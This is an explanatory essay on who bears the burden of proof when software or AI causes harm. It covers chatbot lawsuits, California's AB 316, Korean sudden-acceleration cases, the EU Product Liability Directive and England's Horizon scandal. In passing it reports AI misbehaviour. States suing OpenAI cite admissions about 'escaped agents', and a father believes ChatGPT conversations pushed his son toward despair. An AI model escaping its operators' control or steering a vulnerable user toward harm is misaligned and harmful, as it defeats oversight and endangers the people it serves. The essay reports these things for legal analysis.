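Jean Bookout had to persuade a jury of what had happened inside her car, but a family suing over a chatbot may have the whole conversation in writing. Plaintiffs can also get the logs quickly. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The *Benavides* plaintiffs had a much harder time getting their crash data.

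Complete logs also help the companies, because each side can pick passages from months of conversation, and a company will look for every reply that told the user to get help. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. Habib believes these conversations convinced Mathias he was bound to suffer. The count shows that Mathias and the chatbot kept returning to the subject, but not which of them was steering the conversation there.

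Replaying a conversation in a test is also far cheaper than replaying a crash. An expert can generate a thousand replies to the same message, with and without a safeguard, and count the dangerous ones. But a safer reply would have changed what the user wrote next. Engineers can simulate the road ahead of a car that brakes earlier, but they have no comparable way to simulate how a particular teenager would have responded to a kinder answer. Reruns are therefore good evidence about the design but poor evidence about whether it caused the teenager's death.

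Internal records may matter most because they can show what a company knew, as in Toyota's criminal case. Garcia alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much into a model's words. The states suing OpenAI cite whistleblowers and the company's admissions about its escaped agents.

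### California's AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it covers the whole supply chain. The law should matter most for agents, because a company could otherwise argue that its agent acted on its own.

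The law's effect is limited. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people, which are the defences OpenAI has mainly relied on. The law does not make software a product, determine which company in the chain should pay, or remove the plaintiff's burden of proof. OpenAI might also dispute whether the law applies to deaths that happened before 2026, such as Adam Raine's.

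The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would go further. It would classify AI systems as products, which would end the argument that has divided the California courts. It would also let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. Berbari and Laws report that plaintiffs would have four years to bring a claim. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. It has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

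## Should the manufacturer have to prove that its software was not at fault?

California's AB 316 leaves the burden of proof with the injured person. In South Korea, a car crash that killed a 12-year-old boy started a long argument about moving that burden to the manufacturer.

A law can shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer partly or completely. Under a full reversal, the manufacturer is liable unless it proves that its product was not defective. Under a presumption, which shifts less, the claimant proves one fact and the court then accepts a second, harder-to-prove fact as true unless the manufacturer disproves it. The American malfunction doctrine usually does less than either, because it only allows a jury to infer a defect.

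### Three facts under Korean law

Korea already has a presumption. As The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, explained in 2024, a court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant proves three facts:

1. the damage happened while someone was using the product normally;
2. the cause lay within the manufacturer's practical control;
3. such damage would not normally happen without a defect.

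Korea's transport safety authority received 791 reports of suspected unintended acceleration between 2010 and March 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily, but by that summer the Supreme Court had never upheld an award of damages in such a case. The court's leading decision came from a 1999 suit by 42 Daewoo drivers. The trial court ruled for some of them because their cars lacked a shift lock, a device meant to prevent such accidents. The higher courts disagreed, holding that a car without the device could still be as safe as people ordinarily expect.

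One family won on appeal over a fatal BMW crash in 2018. The appeal court presumed a defect because it found that the car had been in normal use and that the cause lay within BMW's control. BMW took the case to the Supreme Court, where it was still pending in July 2024. Jung Kyung-il, a lawyer who specialises in traffic accidents, pointed out that almost every other court had rejected such claims on the question of normal use. Pressing the wrong pedal does not count as normal use, so a claimant has to show that the driver did not do so before the presumption can help.

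### Thirty seconds in Gangneung

In December 2022, Lee Do-hyun was in the passenger seat of his grandmother's Tivoli Air, a small SUV, in the city of Gangneung. The car hit a compact car in front, then sped on for about 30 seconds, making a loud noise. It crossed four junctions, struck a kerb and fell into an underpass. Do-hyun died and his grandmother was badly hurt.

The family sued the maker, KG Mobility, for 920 million won, or about $650,000. They argued that faulty software in the computer that manages the engine had made the car accelerate, and that the automatic emergency braking should have stopped it. The company relied on the event data recorder, which recorded the accelerator as fully pressed, and on an analysis by the National Forensic Service, which blamed the driver.

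In April 2024, a court-appointed expert supervised a test on the road where the crash happened, using another 2018 Tivoli Air. The Asia Business Daily's *Mismatch with Manufacturer's Shift Pattern* describes the results as the family's lawyer, Ha Jong-seon, presented them. When the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor at 40 km/h, the car reached 73 km/h within two or three seconds. Ha argued that the grandmother's car had gained speed much more slowly, so she could not have been pressing the pedal as hard as the recorder indicated.

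The expert also used the test to dispute KG Mobility's claim that a drop in engine speed shortly before the crash was an ordinary change from third to fourth gear. He compared the speeds in the test with those the company's design data predicted. Only one or two matched, and the rest were off by 4 to 81 km/h.

These results cast doubt on the company's explanation, but they don't show that software opened the throttle. If the car gained less speed than a fully pressed pedal would produce, the throttle may have been only partly open, or the first collision may have damaged the car. Neither possibility would establish who or what opened the throttle. The forensic analysts believed that the car was in neutral when it hit the compact car. A test in drive can't refute that, because a car in neutral does not speed up however hard the driver presses the pedal.

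In May 2025, the court ruled for KG Mobility. It found that the grandmother had probably mistaken the accelerator for the brake, The Asia Business Daily reported. The judges had heard dashcam recordings and the first testimony by a control-unit software expert in a Korean court. In The Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause*, Yeom Geonwoong, a professor of police administration, says the court trusted the recorder because speeds in the road test differed from the recorded ones by only 8 to 14 km/h.

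The recorder's data is strong evidence, but it covers only the last five seconds of a run that lasted about 30. The data also comes from the car's electronics, so a fault in the pedal signal could in principle produce the same reading as a foot on the pedal. Do-hyun's father, Lee Sang-hoon, said that nobody could mistake one pedal for the other for half a minute, and announced that he would appeal. Yeom wants manufacturers to bear the burden of proof, but he thought an appeal would probably fail.

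### Do-hyun's law

Lee had already petitioned the National Assembly to shift the burden of proof to manufacturers, and 50,000 people signed. Members introduced five bills after the crash, but all five lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. Lee therefore started a second petition, which also drew more than 50,000 signatures.

On 1 December 2026, a subcommittee of the National Assembly passed a bill known as Do-hyun's law. It is milder than what Lee had asked for. 정 (2026), in *급발진 입증 부담 낮춘 '도현이법', 정무위 소위 통과...車·가전 등 모든 제조물 적용*, gives its main terms:

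- The claimant no longer has to prove the second fact, that the cause lay within the manufacturer's control. The first and third remain.
- A court can order the manufacturer to produce material needed to prove the defect or the damage. If the company refuses without good reason, the court may accept the claimant's allegations as true.
- The court can order the people who see trade secrets in this material to keep them confidential.
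- The rules cover all products, including household appliances, but only in lawsuits filed after the law takes effect.

The full committee planned to vote on the bill on 3 December. It would then go to the legislation committee, and the bill's supporters hoped to finish before the end of the year. Because of the last term, the bill would not help the Lee family in the suit they have already brought.

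Dropping the second fact makes sense, because a driver could hardly prove it without taking the car apart or studying its design documents. But dropping it would probably have made no difference in Gangneung, because the court found that the grandmother had pressed the wrong pedal, which rules out the first fact. The disclosure orders could matter more, since evidence about the software might help a driver show that she was using the car normally. Ha is sceptical of those too. He objects that the family would still have to pay for analysing the software, which can cost billions of won.

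### Why base rates matter

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. Korea's state testing institute investigated 149 suspected cases of unintended acceleration that the media had reported in 2025. Financial News' *Investigations into Alleged Sudden Acceleration* (2026) reports that the institute attributed 109 of them, or 73%, to pedal misapplication. The other 40 were still open in January 2026, and the institute had not confirmed a vehicle defect in any of the cases.

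A full reversal of the burden could therefore make manufacturers pay for a lot of drivers' mistakes. Suppose that 100 drivers sue, and that:

- a driver whose software really failed can prove it 20% of the time;
- a manufacturer can prove a pedal error, where there was one, 80% of the time;
- neither side ever proves something false.

The number of wrong results then depends on how often software is really to blame.

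| Who must prove the cause | Wrong results if software caused 5 of the 100 crashes | Wrong results if it caused 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | 4 drivers wrongly lose | 24 drivers wrongly lose |
| The manufacturer | 19 drivers wrongly win | 14 drivers wrongly win |

If s is the share of crashes that software caused, moving the burden reduces the number of mistakes only when

0.8 × s > 0.2 × (1 − s),

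which means that s has to be more than 20%. In the Korean figures, s could be as high as 27% only if software had caused every one of the 40 open cases. Since all the completed investigations blamed the driver, this is very unlikely.

Better records change the result considerably. If recorders let the manufacturer prove 98% of pedal errors, and software faults remained as hard for drivers to prove, moving the burden would reduce mistakes once s passed about 2.4%. The Korean investigations do not rule out a rate like that. Even if software caused 2.7% of crashes, a random sample of 109 cases would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

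The count also depends on investigators being able to recognise a software fault. The National Forensic Service analysed 364 suspected cases from 2019 to 2023 and found no defect in any. Kim Pil-su, who chairs a Korean research association on unintended acceleration, complains that the service checks the recorder for malfunctions but does not look for the cause of the acceleration. More checks of this kind would not find a fault that leaves no trace.

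One kind of mistake may also be worse than the other. A family that wrongly loses its case bears the whole loss from a death, whereas a company that wrongly pays can spread the cost over its customers. Someone who thinks the first mistake is five times as bad would shift the burden of proof in this example at a much lower s, about 5%.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has chosen presumptions over a full reversal of the burden of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which claimants had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link with little help.

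Software is a product under the new directive, whether it comes inside a car or runs on a company's servers. This includes AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive would therefore settle much of the argument over apps that has divided American courts. But mere information is not a product, so a company could still argue that a chatbot's words are only information.

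A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product can be expected to change as it learns. Under the directive, claimants can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial losses.

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must also protect trade secrets. It can require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand, which matters when the evidence is a table of model weights. The company can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

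Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, then eases it in five situations.

1. If the company fails to disclose evidence it should have disclosed, the court presumes a defect. The company may still prove that the product was safe, but it would be hard to do so convincingly while holding back its records.
2. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. The company can answer that it obeyed the rule, or that the rule was about a different danger.
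3. If an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances, the court presumes a defect. The directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The company could respond that someone had damaged the bottle after it was sold.
4. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. The company can rebut this by showing that something else did.
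5. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it. The company can dispute the difficulty, or produce tests and records that point to another cause.

The fifth presumption is the one most obviously designed with AI in mind. The directive's introductory text mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and says a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that she faces excessive difficulties.

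The presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. In Germany, a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, so a rule that accepts a likely defect gives claimants real help. In Ireland, claimants already win by showing that a fact is more likely than not. If "likely" also means "more likely than not", the presumption adds almost nothing there. The EU's Court of Justice will probably have to define the word.

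If this law had applied in Gangneung, the family would have had a better chance of obtaining KG Mobility's software and test records. But sudden acceleration is an obvious malfunction only if the driver was not pressing the accelerator. The court could also have accepted that software is hard to examine and still found a defect unlikely, given the recorder data and the base rates.

### National laws and the directive that failed

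Each EU member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft in September 2025. States can't make the presumptions stronger or weaker, but they have some choice over whether companies may escape liability for defects that science could not have detected at the time.

If a state is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The old rules continue to apply to products that were already on the market when the new rules took effect. For years, two people hurt by similar cars could therefore face different burdens of proof because one car reached the market in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

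The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It covered claims based on fault, so people could have used it against businesses operating an AI system as well as against manufacturers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some circumstances they would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one, but the claimant would normally still have had to prove the fault.

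In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement. This matters little to someone hit by a car, who can use the Product Liability Directive. But someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI system suffers a financial harm, so her claim depends on national law.

### A learned model under the presumptions

Suppose the hypothetical crash involving the woman with the bicycle happens in the EU, under the new law. The car's braking model failed in 40 of the expert's 1,000 variants of the scene, and a later version failed in 8.

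The claimant could begin by asking for the model, the crash images and the maker's night tests. Her claim is plausible because the car has pedestrian braking and did not brake. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. The rule is less useful if the maker has deleted the old model, because Article 9 of the directive covers only evidence "at its disposal". A judge might still be suspicious of the deletion, but the directive does not state a general duty to keep old models.

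The presumption about safety rules depends on what the rules require. If the law required the braking system only to pass tests in daylight, failing to detect someone at night would not violate it. Such a failure is also not an obvious malfunction like an exploding bottle, since the better version also fails to detect some people. A court might find an obvious malfunction if the car had driven into a pedestrian at noon on an empty road.

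She would therefore rely mainly on the fifth presumption. It would be excessively difficult to explain why the weights led the software to miss her, but not to show that a defect is likely. The expert's comparison gives at least an 80% chance that the later version would have braked for her. The maker would reply that, under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. She would then need further evidence, such as the maker's advertising or the 12 bicycle scenes in its safety tests.

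Once she had the presumption, the maker could try to rebut it by running the later version on the actual crash images. If that version also missed her, that would be good evidence that the shortcoming did not cause this crash. The maker could also show that its model did as well at night as any model then available. That argument is weaker, because the question is what safety people are entitled to expect, and a whole industry can fall short of that.

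The directive is stricter about updates than American law. A maker that keeps control of its software can be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the car safe. If the later version was ready in September and the crash happened in December, the maker could not defend itself just by saying that the software was up to date when the car was sold. The directive also doesn't let a company pay a victim less because a third party shares the blame. The maker would owe the woman the full amount and could then try to recover part of it from the inattentive driver. In *Benavides*, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensation was cut to a third because the driver was also at fault.

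### The opposite rule in England

English courts take the opposite approach to computer records used as evidence, presuming that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, anyone using such a record in a criminal case had to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement had become impractical, and Parliament repealed it.

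The Post Office's Horizon system shows how badly this can go wrong. Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, recorded the takings of local post offices. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated the sub-postmaster who ran the branch as a thief. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of them.

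In December 2019, a civil court found that bugs in Horizon could produce false shortfalls. The experts in that case had been able to study Fujitsu's records of known errors. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 and concluded that the Post Office had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

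The presumption was one cause, and the Post Office's failure to investigate properly and disclose what it knew was another. The two problems made each other worse, because a sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption only with evidence of errors, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

The presumption also rests on a base-rate error. In an invented example, 10,000 branches use the software. In a typical month, one manager steals money and the software wrongly reports a shortfall at one other branch. The software is right about 99.99% of branches, but wrong about one of the two that show a shortfall. A prosecutor looks only at those two, so the software's accuracy elsewhere is little evidence that either manager stole money.

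In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the rule in criminal cases. Bringing back the old requirement for every device would be burdensome, since nearly all evidence now passes through a computer and ordinary text messages don't need an expert to vouch for them. The ministry therefore considered treating routine digital material differently from the output of more complex software. A sensible rule might also require whoever relies on such software to disclose its known errors before a court presumes that it worked correctly.

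Even a correct presumption that the computer was working properly would prove little about whether a learned model's output was right. A vision model that mistakes one cyclist in 25 for something else may be working as it always does. A prosecutor who used the model's label as evidence against a driver would need to show how often such labels are right.

### Who should bear the doubt?

The best argument for moving the burden of proof to the manufacturer is that it has the evidence and knows how to read it. A Seoul court ruled against a Volvo driver in April 2024 but said the law should make things easier for people like her, since no Korean claimant had ever won a final judgment in such a case. Yeom would make the manufacturer find the cause, because it knows the car best. Yeom's proposal would also answer Ha's complaint about disclosure, since the company would have to pay for the analysis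 instead of handing a family 280,000 lines of code.

However, a manufacturer that knows how its car works may still not know what happened in a particular case. If a fault left no trace, KG Mobility's engineers are guessing too. Fully reversing the burden of proof then makes the company pay because nobody knows the cause, which is a form of insurance. That may be good policy, but it is closer to the strict liability that some scholars want for driverless cars than to a rule about evidence, and legislators should defend it on those terms.

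Moving the burden of proof would also change what companies record. In *St. John*, the missing log was inconclusive, so Toyota lost little by not having one. A manufacturer that had to disprove every claim would want to know where the driver's foot was, and might point a small camera at the pedals. Such recordings could be the most useful effect of the reform, because they would help both honest drivers and honest companies. They would also raise privacy objections, and a company that chose what to record might leave out anything that could embarrass it.

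Opponents worry about false claims. Korean drivers who kill someone often say the car accelerated by itself, and the threat of prison gives them a strong reason to. *Driver of '14 Casualties' City Hall Station Wrong-Way Incident, Sentence Reduced* (Financial News, 2025) reports that an appeal court rejected this explanation from a man who had killed nine people in Seoul, and sentenced him to five years. *급발진 아닌 과실”…‘14명 사상’ 우도 돌진사고 60대 렌터카 운전자 금고 4년* (임, 2026) reports a four-year sentence after a similar crash on the island of Udo. If manufacturers had to disprove such claims in civil suits, more drivers would probably make them, and a smaller share would involve real faults. Penalties for lying would not solve this, because most mistaken drivers are probably sincere.

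The civil rule on who must prove fault need not affect these criminal trials. A prosecutor must prove the driver's guilt regardless of what a manufacturer would have to prove in a lawsuit. A court could reasonably doubt both that the driver was at fault and that the car was.

Korea's Fair Trade Commission, which oversees the product liability law, opposed fully reversing the burden of proof. It said that no country makes manufacturers prove their innocence merely because someone claims to have suffered damage. The EU's directive does not require this either. The commission also pointed out that the burden would fall on small parts makers, which may be unable to afford the records and experts that a large carmaker can. Ministries discussing the change in 2023 worried that it would make cars more expensive.

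Requiring the manufacturer to prove that its software was not at fault could hinder innovation or encourage it. A company that has to explain every failure might keep using older, simpler software even where a learned model would save more lives. It might instead build learned models that are easier to test, and keep the old versions so that it can rerun them. The effect depends on what evidence courts accept as a rebuttal. If a court accepts well-designed tests of how often the model fails, a careful company can meet the burden. If it demands an explanation of how the model's weights produced the failure, hardly any company can, and reversing the burden of proof amounts to strict liability.

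The case for moving the burden of proof is also much stronger for some products than for others. The Korean base rates are so unfavourable to claimants because a driver can press the wrong pedal. A robotaxi has no driver to make that mistake, and its sensors record most of what happened. When a robotaxi hits a pedestrian standing still in plain view, a defect is a much more likely explanation than it was in Gangneung, and the company can check for one by rerunning the model.

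For ordinary cars, a narrower rule would shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer only when it lacks a record that it could cheaply have kept and that would have settled the dispute. In *Belville*, the judge refused to make Ford prove a negative, but a company that stores the pedal position, the throttle angle and its software's errors can offer those records as positive evidence. Someone would still have to decide in advance which records a car should keep. Otherwise, after any crash, the claimant's expert could name another signal that the manufacturer should have saved.
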